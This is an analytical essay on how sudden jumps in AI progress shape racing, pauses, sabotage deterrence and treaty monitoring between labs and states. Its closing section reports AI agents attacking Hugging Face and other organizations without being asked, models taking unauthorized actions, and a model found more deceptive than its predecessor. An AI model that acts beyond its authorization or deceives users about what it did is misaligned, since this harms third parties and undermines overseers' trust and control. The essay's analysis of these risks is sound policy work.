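Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a more general formula, in which the hazard grows with speed raised to a power *ζ*. The danger of covering a given distance is then proportional to

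speed^(*ζ* − 1).

When *ζ* is 1, speed does not affect the danger, as in Gan's model. Doubling the speed doubles the danger when *ζ* is 2 and cuts it by 29 percent when *ζ* is a half.

If we recalculate Gan's year-long pause with *ζ* = 2 and keep the danger of the uninterrupted takeoff at 75 percent, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe to about 78 percent instead of lowering it to 70. The pause makes no difference when *ζ* is about 1.6. Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI. It would be above 1 if people needed a fixed amount of time to notice a problem and agree on what to do, because a faster lab would get further before anyone reacted. It would be below 1 if one safeguard could cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many biology labs are at work.

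The case against a pause depends on whether unused computing power would lead to sudden jumps once the pause ended. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang" among many ways a pause could backfire. In this scenario, hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, and the explosive advances that followed would be riskier than steady ones. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause could last until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous models, and then nobody could control them. Gan reports a similar warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

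An overhang also makes such an agreement harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan estimates that a country that starts six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months of secret development to catch up if it broke the agreement on the first day. If it waited two years, it would have more chips and need less than six months.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are skeptical of slowing down for a different reason. If the danger comes from technology that already exists, a civilization that stops advancing is exposed to it forever, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Moving faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage, and a sudden jump skips the stages in between. In this model, a jump is the safest way through a dangerous period, provided that what follows is safer. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk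 is typically positive and may easily be high.

They also give an example where this fails. Suppose safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. AI safety research may be like this, because it takes time to understand a new kind of system.

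Gan's full scenario is closer to this example, since safety knowledge accumulates month by month. When safety research is useful, an overhang is harmful even if danger is only proportional to speed. Suppose the labs pause for a year near the start and move their research computing into safety. If they then follow their original schedule a year late, the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent. If they instead put half of their computing power back into research and catch up, the probability is about 20 percent, because they reach the most dangerous stages with less safety knowledge.

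After a year's growth, the labs need only an eighth of their computing power to keep to the original schedule, and they could use the rest for customers or safety. The overhang would do no harm if every lab held back in this way, but a lab in a race has little reason to, since its rivals could overtake it by using a little more. So the rule that starts the pause would have to keep limiting how much computing power labs use after the pause ends.

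### Early or late

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach AGI quickly and then wait for a short time, perhaps some months or a few years, before deploying it fully. In this paper he considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of ordinary causes during a long delay. He also assumes that safety research is most productive just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system.

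Gan tests part of this disagreement. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, a pause at the start is still best. If half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later models, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent. Bostrom expects a much sharper burst of progress than a tripling, which would favor a later pause more strongly.

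A short, late pause has the advantage of leaving a small overhang. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But it requires the developer to have a lead, and Bostrom thinks current leads are a few months at most.

### A threshold that everyone can see

Labs may also get a leap from scale alone, by crossing a threshold where a new ability appears all at once. The evidence for sharp thresholds is weak, because the two leaps that Shah and colleagues describe each came with about ten times as much computing power. If labs doubled their computing power every six months, they would take about 20 months to reach a tenfold increase, and if they trained models along the way, they would probably see the ability emerge gradually. But a sharp threshold remains possible,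 and how it would change the race depends on whether the labs know where it is.

Suppose all the labs know how large a training run must be to produce a decisive new ability. Each lab can then work out when it will have enough chips. A lab with 25 percent more chips than its rival gets there about two months earlier, regardless of luck, so the labs rush to acquire computing power.

Gan's labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. A lab that moved its customer share to training would reach the threshold about five and a half months earlier, while moving its safety share would save only 25 days. Money and customers therefore matter much more than safety computing in determining which lab gets there first, unless two labs are within a few weeks of each other.

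Skipping tests is a greater temptation. A lab that is two months behind can win by skipping three months of tests, unless the leader skips enough of its own. Both labs know exactly how far apart they are, so this is close to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. A larger gap in computing power makes the race safer, because a lab that is a year ahead can run all its tests and still beat a rival that skips three months of them.

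Large data centers also take a long time to plan and build, and Epoch AI expects that time to grow as training runs do. Competitors and governments can therefore often see well in advance who will reach a known threshold first. Governments could then require tests or permission for any training run near the threshold. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. A known threshold makes racing more tempting but also easier to regulate.

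### A threshold that nobody can locate

If nobody knows where the threshold for a sudden jump is, any training run larger than all previous ones might cross it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be in any of the next ten doublings of computing power. A run twice as large as the previous record then has a 10 percent chance of crossing it, and a run four times as large has a 20 percent chance. The date of the breakthrough is very hard to forecast, but this uncertainty may not calm a race, because a developer can improve its odds with a larger run.

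It doesn't, because a bigger run is a better ticket. Suppose two labs each train a new model every six months, taking turns, so that one of them starts a run every three months. Their computing power doubles every six months. If they are equal, each new run is 41 percent larger than the one before it, and each lab has an even chance of crossing the threshold first. If one lab has *r* times as much computing power as the other, its chance is

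1/2 + log₂ *r*,

until *r* reaches about 1.41. At that point, the smaller lab's runs never set a record, and it can't win at all.

| Computing power compared with rival | Chance of crossing an unknown threshold first |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 percent more | 64% |
| 20 percent more | 76% |
| 41 percent more | 100% |

Moving the 5 percent safety share into research gives a lab 10 percent more research computing. When progress came from many separate experiments, this raised the lab's chance of winning from 50 to about 52 percent. When a breakthrough depends on the size of a lab's largest run, the same move raises that chance to 64 percent, although the breakthrough is just as hard to predict. Unpredictability therefore weakens the motive to cut corners much less in this case than when luck could favor any lab.

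The example assumes that the labs' turns are fixed. If both could start a run whenever they liked, the one with more chips would always pass each size first, and an unknown threshold would be no different from a known one. The only uncertainty would be when the breakthrough comes, and the labs would share it equally.

Failed runs would not discourage the labs much either. Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that a threshold exists in the next ten doublings, and that it is equally likely to be at any of them. The first doubling then has a 5 percent chance of crossing it. If five doublings fail, the labs should be more doubtful that a threshold exists, but fewer places remain where it could be, and the next doubling has a 6.7 percent chance. After nine failures the chance is 9.1 percent. Cost eventually stops the labs, because it doubles each time. If crossing the threshold is worth $1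 trillion to a lab, a 5 percent chance justifies spending up to $50 billion on a run.

Epoch AI thinks investors could in theory pay for several more tenfold increases in computing power at once, but that uncertain returns will make them proceed in smaller steps. That would keep labs from getting many chances at a new ability at the same time. Smaller steps would also be safer if the new ability is dangerous, because a large step can take a lab past a danger without warning.

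### Who can win

The table compares two labs that are level until one of them moves its safety computing into research.

| What decides the race | Who can arrive first | Chance of winning for the lab that gives up safety computing |
|---|---|---|
| An idea that takes little computing power to find | Any lab, or a small outside team | About 50% |
| The best result from many separate experiments | Any lab, in proportion to the experiments it runs | 52% |
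| An unknown scale threshold | Only labs training the largest models | 64% |
| A known scale threshold | The lab with the most computing power | 100% |

The last row assumes the rival doesn't respond. If it gives up its own safety computing too, the labs are level again and both are less safe.

Unpredictable progress does the most to discourage cutting corners in the first row, where a small team might win with eight chips. But that team would probably need far more chips to turn its idea into transformative AI, and the companies that have them could copy the idea if it were published or buy it if it were secret. Those companies would then compete to apply the idea on the largest scale, and the winner would also gain the unused potential of the chips already in its data centers.

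## Rival states: agreements, surprise and preventive action

Unlike companies, governments can respond to a rival's AI progress by signing treaties and inspecting each other's data centers. They can also sabotage the rival's project or go to war over it.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the blog AI Prospects, argues that unpredictable progress should make governments cautious. New algorithms may get around the limits on computing power that a government's strategy relies on. As AI makes experiments cheaper, labs can try stranger designs, and unexpected leaps become more likely. Governments also can't be sure what their rivals know. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it came to light in 2023. Even a state that gets ahead in AI may find that its new weapons fail in war. Since nobody can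 be confident of winning, the essay concludes that governments should prefer arrangements that protect them whoever is ahead, such as verified limits on weapons and more investment in defense.

This argument works only while the uncertainty lasts. According to the essay, a state convinced it was losing might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above the sea off a rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centers hundreds of kilometers inland without directly killing anyone. A jump that put one state clearly ahead could therefore end the caution that unpredictability had produced.

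In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether uncertainty is calming. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how strong their rivals are or what they intend, as from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps would prefer progress that is faster and easier for everyone to see. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners to keep up. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 fit Brundage's forecast better. If it is right, the ambiguous period will already be short, and speeding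 up would do little to shorten it.

The AI Prospects essay is mostly about uncertainty over who will win, whereas Kreps worries about uncertainty over what a rival is doing today, which encourages each side to assume the worst.

### When both states speed up

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI. In its model, two states each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One state is certain to reach AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either state accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the extra danger.

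Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A state that accelerates gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, both states accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than *c*, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration. A state whose rival is already accelerating faces the cost *c* whatever it does, so it always does better to accelerate too.

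For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first state to build it and 25 to the second, and a state that holds back has a 40 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. A state that accelerates alone gains 7.5, before subtracting the danger of accelerating. If that danger lowers its payoff by 5, both states accelerate, and each ends up with 57.5 instead of the 62.5 it would get if both held back. If the danger lowers its payoff by 10, they can both hold back.

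As with the two labs, unpredictability makes it easier for the states to hold back, and jumps make it harder. If progress is so hard to predict that the careful state still has a 45 percent chance of finishing first, accelerating gains only 3.75, and the states can hold back even when the loss from the danger is 5. If a jump also leaves the state that finishes second with nothing, the gain rises to 5, which equals the loss, so the states are on the borderline between holding back and accelerating.

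The model assumes that one hurrying state causes as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. If a second hurrying state added more than 7.5 to the cost in the example, a state would have reason to hold back even while its rival hurried.

They also study a version in which the states choose again in every round, and AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability. Until it arrives, the states earn returns from ordinary, incremental AI progress. If each state must keep the same pace throughout, these returns support restraint only when a careful state earns more from ordinary AI than a hurrying one. That seems doubtful, since the hurrying state would probably have better products to sell.

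Incremental progress helps more if states can punish each other. Suppose each state earns 2 per round when both are careful and 1 when both hurry. A state that hurries alone earns 4, and its careful rival earns nothing. Both start out careful, but if either hurries, both hurry from then on. With the numbers above and a loss of 5 from danger, this arrangement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 60 percent. If second place were worthless, the limit would be 46 percent. The threat of punishment is weaker when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because a state that hurries then expects fewer later rounds in which its rival could punish it.

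The arrangement also depends on uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. If both states knew that it would arrive in round ten, neither could punish the other afterward, so both would hurry in that round. Because they would expect this, neither could preserve future cooperation by being careful in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Unpredictable timing therefore helps to sustain cooperation, provided AGI is unlikely to be very close.

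Repeated interaction doesn't make rivalry more stable in every model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding repeated rounds, sudden "wonder weapons" or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

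### How much danger makes restraint possible

People who oppose a pause often say that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026), a philosophy teacher replies that it becomes a stag hunt instead when the danger is large enough. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and to catch a rabbit alone if not.

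Suppose that winning the race with a safe AI is worth *W*, that losing to a rival's safe AI costs the same amount, and that a disaster costs both sides *D*. If neither side builds the AI, nothing changes. Whoever builds it loses control of it with probability *q*. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

This is negative, so holding back is better, when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

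If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 percent. The post is partly a response to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a cutoff of 50 percent only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

One reader replied that a leader might value winning much more than this, because a safe superintelligence could keep that leader from dying of old age. The cutoff would then be higher. The author doubts that most government decision-makers currently think this way.

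Uncertainty about whether a project will succeed doesn't change the cutoff. If a state that builds alone has a one in ten chance of succeeding, its expected gain and the danger it creates are both a tenth as large, so the comparison between them doesn't change. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, luck makes restraint easier, because hurrying creates the same danger however little it helps.

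Even above the cutoff, each side still has to trust the other. A state should hold back only if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than

(1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*).

The table applies this to a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. The last column repeats the calculation with losing three times as bad, as it might be if a jump left the loser permanently behind.

| Chance of disaster | Trust needed if losing costs as much as winning gains | Trust needed if losing costs three times as much |
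|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

The post is right that the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise the amount of trust each side needs, and trust may be what the United States and China lack most. The post leaves politics aside and treats verification as the main difficulty.

The result also depends on the assumption that the first AI to arrive decides the whole outcome. The author finds that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, holding back can be the better choice whatever the rival does.

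### Why a foreseen jump can start a war

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. According to the standard explanation, developed by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, such wars can happen even when both sides would prefer a deal, because a state that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength.

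Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for ten years. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 50 and give the winner everything. Fighting now is therefore worth 450 to either of them. Now suppose that AGI will make one state so strong next year that the other's chance of winning falls to 20 percent. From then on, the stronger state needs to concede only what its rival could expect to get by fighting, which is 130 over the remaining nine years. Even if the stronger state also gave up all of this year's 100, its rival would get only 230, so the rival does better to attack now.

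A peaceful deal would spare both sides the losses of the war. The rising state could promise to keep sharing equally, but next year it would have no reason to do so.

If the weaker state's chance of winning fell by three percentage points a year instead, there would be no war. It could accept up to 100 in compensation this year and still get 373 by fighting next year, which together can exceed the 450 it would get by fighting now. In this example, peace is possible as long as its chance of winning next year stays above about 44 percent. A sudden large drop would prevent the yearly deals that a gradual decline allows.

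Uncertainty about the jump also makes peace easier to keep. If there is a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives next year and cuts the weaker state's odds to 20 percent, its average odds fall by only three points, the same as in the gradual case. The states can keep the peace as long as that chance stays below about 18 percent. A jump that nobody foresees can't provoke an attack beforehand, and one that might come at any time is less likely to provoke an attack than one expected on a known date. So warning helps regulators and safety researchers prepare, but it also gives a frightened rival time to attack.

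All this assumes that war is not too destructive for either side to start. If it cost each side 500 in the example, neither ever would. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI probably won't let a state escape this deterrent. To disarm a nuclear rival, it would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never test. A perfect missile defense would be even harder, and a rival could get around it by smuggling bombs in. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that being first to AGI is unlikely to bring a sudden military advantage that would justify a panicked response.

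He may be right about the weapons, but governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if that strike was technically impossible. Fearon also recognizes that small improvements in the ability to strike first could be dangerous in a crisis, when each side fears the other is about to use them. Nuclear weapons also protect a country's territory much better than they protect its computers from cyberattacks.

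### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The idea is that no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run or physically damage a data center.

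*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why rivals might feel they have to act. Once a state has automated AI research, a small lead could grow very quickly until its competitors are greatly outmatched. Sabotage therefore has to come early, while the lead is still small and hard to see.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies two ways this could go wrong. The United States and China might miss a real advance, or they might mistake normal activity for a threat and respond with sabotage. For example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive advance. Its opponent's intelligence agencies would notice a real advance 80 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when the rival wasn't close to one. About 70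 percent of their alarms would then be false. If progress were easier to observe, and they noticed 95 percent of real advances with a false alarm rate of only 2 percent, about 29 percent of their alarms would be false.

Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues criticize the plan on other grounds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone stopped it could also prevent the attack. That gives each side a reason to hurry, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

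Sudden jumps in AI progress make most of these problems worse. If a jump takes everyone by surprise, the threat of sabotage comes too late. If progress is smooth, rivals can follow it, but no single step is alarming enough to justify an attack. The threat works best against a jump that everyone can see coming, but a frightened state then also has the strongest reason to attack without waiting for proof.

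Brundage suggests a more specific threat, in which states would first agree on safety and security standards, and other countries would respond to a violation with trade measures or, in extreme cases, force. Everyone would then know what counts as a violation. But Brundage points out that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate, and a jump may not leave that much time.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. This gradual progress would reduce the temptation to strike, although Mazarr concedes that one sharp threshold could bring it back. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their own systems hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout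 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to focus on resilience, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

The results of 2026 partly support Mazarr's picture, since AI improved much faster in some fields than in others. But mathematics changed within months, and a government that saw a similar change in cyberwarfare might not find it gradual. Resilience would still help, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting whether or not anyone foresaw the advance. One drawback of resilience is that hiding and scattering data centers makes them harder to inspect.

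### How long an agreement can last

States that agree to pause need to detect a breach in time to respond. In Gan's model of a pause, they have until a cheating follower catches up with the leader. That takes 12 months if the cheating starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two. The follower is only six months behind when the pause begins, but 81 percent of its progress then comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

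The time shrinks because an overhang builds up as both countries keep adding chips, while the visible gap between them stays the same. In Powell's theory, a rival's power visibly shifts, but here only its ability to break out grows.

Gan then asks when both countries would choose to cooperate. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and the other gets 0.6. If the other country does find out in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1. A country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of discovery is at least 32 percent.

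At the start of the pause, with 12 months to find a breach, this requires inspections that would find one in about 31 months on average. After two years, inspections must find one in about 15 months on average, which costs twice as much. The cost per country rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.5 after 18.9 months. At that point it equals what each country gains by not racing, and the countries would no longer choose to renew the agreement. The table shows how that date changes under different assumptions.

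| Assumption changed | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the period the model covers) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
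| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The last row matters most for the United States and China if their computing power becomes more equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the original follower, and neither country would pay for that at the assumed price.

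Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. A 32 percent chance of discovery only makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Racing is always a possible outcome too, even when cooperation would work.

Extreme danger can make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's main scenario, racing from the start leads to a catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and a 36-month pause lowers this to 2.3 percent. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The rival knows this, so the leader's threat to resume racing doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

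These benefits also assume that the first country to finish its takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

Gan's clock is predictable, because both countries know how fast their computing power is growing and can plan stricter inspections or an earlier restart. A surprise in research would be harder to manage. Inspectors could in principle account for most of a country's computing power, because they can count its chips and, as Brundage notes, a chip can do only so many calculations a second. They have no similar way to track ideas. By Gan's formula, a follower with equal computing power that secretly found a way to double its research speed would catch up in 2.4 months instead of 4.4. At half the assumed monitoring cost, the two countries need only 3.45 months to respond, so they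 could have started an agreement before the discovery. The discovery would make that agreement unenforceable, and only the follower would know. To guard against this in advance, each country would have to spend about 2.2 on monitoring, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

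## What AI companies did when they expected jumps, and when they met them

Besides models of how competitors might respond to sudden progress, there is now some evidence of how AI companies have responded. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a leap, and says this expectation made it more careful. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic encountered several surprises, and both slowed part of their work.

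### GPT-2 and the "discontinuous moment"

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, describes how the company acted when it expected a leap. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a "discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On this view, a developer can't learn much about AGI from using today's models, so it can only practice for AGI by treating each model with much more caution than the model's abilities seem to call for. OpenAI wrote that this is how it treated GPT-2, the language model it held back in 2019 for fear of misuse.

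OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from people using the current one, so it releases its models step by step.

This is the closest thing to testimony from a leading lab that expecting a jump makes a developer careful. However, OpenAI was careful with GPT-2 because it wanted practice for a day when it would get only one try, which had nothing to do with its rivals. In the race models, unpredictable progress makes competitors less inclined to rush because hurrying does little for their chances of winning.

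The change of view also made caution less expensive. A company that expects a jump has to hold back products to be careful, and so loses sales, while one that expects smooth progress can count the release itself as a safety measure because it learns from its users. The safest choice is then often the most profitable one too. OpenAI may well be right about this, but it also has a financial reason to want it to be true.

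### The dispute over what happened in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model and its source code. It gave a few news outlets a demonstration version. Many academic researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released a partial version and, months later, the full model. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, the decision to hold GPT-2 back came from the policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Dario Amodei led the team that built it.

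Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, took part in the discussions about the GPT-2 release and rejects the company's account of it. He wrote that none of the caution rested on thinking AGI would be discontinuous (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which is the policy it now presents as new. He also worried that the new account makes earlier caution look like a mistake, so that anyone who wants to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

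If Brundage is right, GPT-2 is not evidence for the claim, because the fear that people would misuse it doesn't depend on how AGI arrives, and OpenAI would have been just as careful if it had expected gradual progress. The two accounts could both be partly true, since people at the company may have supported the same plan for different reasons. But OpenAI gave its explanation six years later, in a document that defends its current policy, and Brundage's objection is a good reason to give that explanation little weight.

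Another critic doubted that the new view was coherent. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* belongs to a series in which individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, give their own views. The author points out that OpenAI describes progress as continuous, yet expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, with the change starting within a few years. The author finds that forecast reasonable but not reassuring, because predicting chaos doesn't make it safe.

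The author also suspects that OpenAI changed its beliefs to fit its conduct. Many of its decisions would look dangerously misguided by the standards of its earlier statements, so it needed to have changed its mind about something. If so, OpenAI came to expect smooth progress because it wanted to keep releasing models, and that expectation wasn't what made it less careful.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from uncertainty. OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles, which it takes to mean learning by releasing models rather than from theory alone. The critic sees a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone as a reason to wait. Uncertainty will therefore make a company cautious only if the company doubts that it can learn what it needs to know along the way.

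Robert Trager, one of Emery-Xu's co-authors on the race models, told Nolan that step-by-step release works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from earlier ones. Large changes between releases pose the same problem as large steps toward a danger threshold, which can carry a developer past the warning signs.

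In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a much stronger model that it said could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system and browser, but it did not let the public use it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later described holding the model back from February to June, and thought Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by doing so. Anthropic was responding to a dangerous ability it had seen for itself, and its decision did not depend on a theory about how AGI will arrive.

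### Runaway agents and paused training

The surprises of the summer of 2026 were mostly about how models behaved. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked the company's servers, although nobody had asked them to. Nine days later, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September.

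In response, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that two incidents led to Anthropic's decision, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had earlier argued it would have no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September.

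These are the clearest cases of an unexpected event making AI companies slow down. But the companies learned that their models were less under control than they had thought. A lab that learns this should become more careful whether progress is smooth or jumpy, because it now thinks its own speed adds more danger. The labs learned nothing from the hacking incidents about how much speed would help them win.

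In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

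The signers evidently didn't think that unpredictability had reduced the pressure to compete. The wording was broad so that many people could sign it, which makes it weak evidence of how strongly any one of them felt. But if researchers believed that luck would decide the race, at least some of them would probably say that their companies could slow down alone without losing much.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, after the Hugging Face attack, he feared that a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger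 ones, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from the extra time. Bostrom makes a similar case for pausing late.

Unexpectedly fast progress therefore seems to have made the head of a leading lab more cautious. However, Amodei mostly asked for limits that would bind every company. He committed Anthropic to only one step alone, giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which doesn't slow anything down. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

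### A shelved model and an accord

On September 28, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet OpenAI's standard for staying within the tasks users had authorized and for telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks, but it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also tried to use outside tools even when this could be risky, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

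By OpenAI's account, routine tests prompted the decision. The result was something of a surprise, because a newer model had turned out worse than an older one in ways that matter for safety. That is a problem for the theory that each model teaches a developer how to make the next one safe. But the tests caught the problem before the public had the model, and OpenAI could drop it without losing much because another version would follow soon. It kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If each new model were a huge leap, a developer would lose far more by giving one up. This case fits the view that gradual progress makes caution easier at least as well as it fits the opposite view.

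OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day OpenAI gave up its release.

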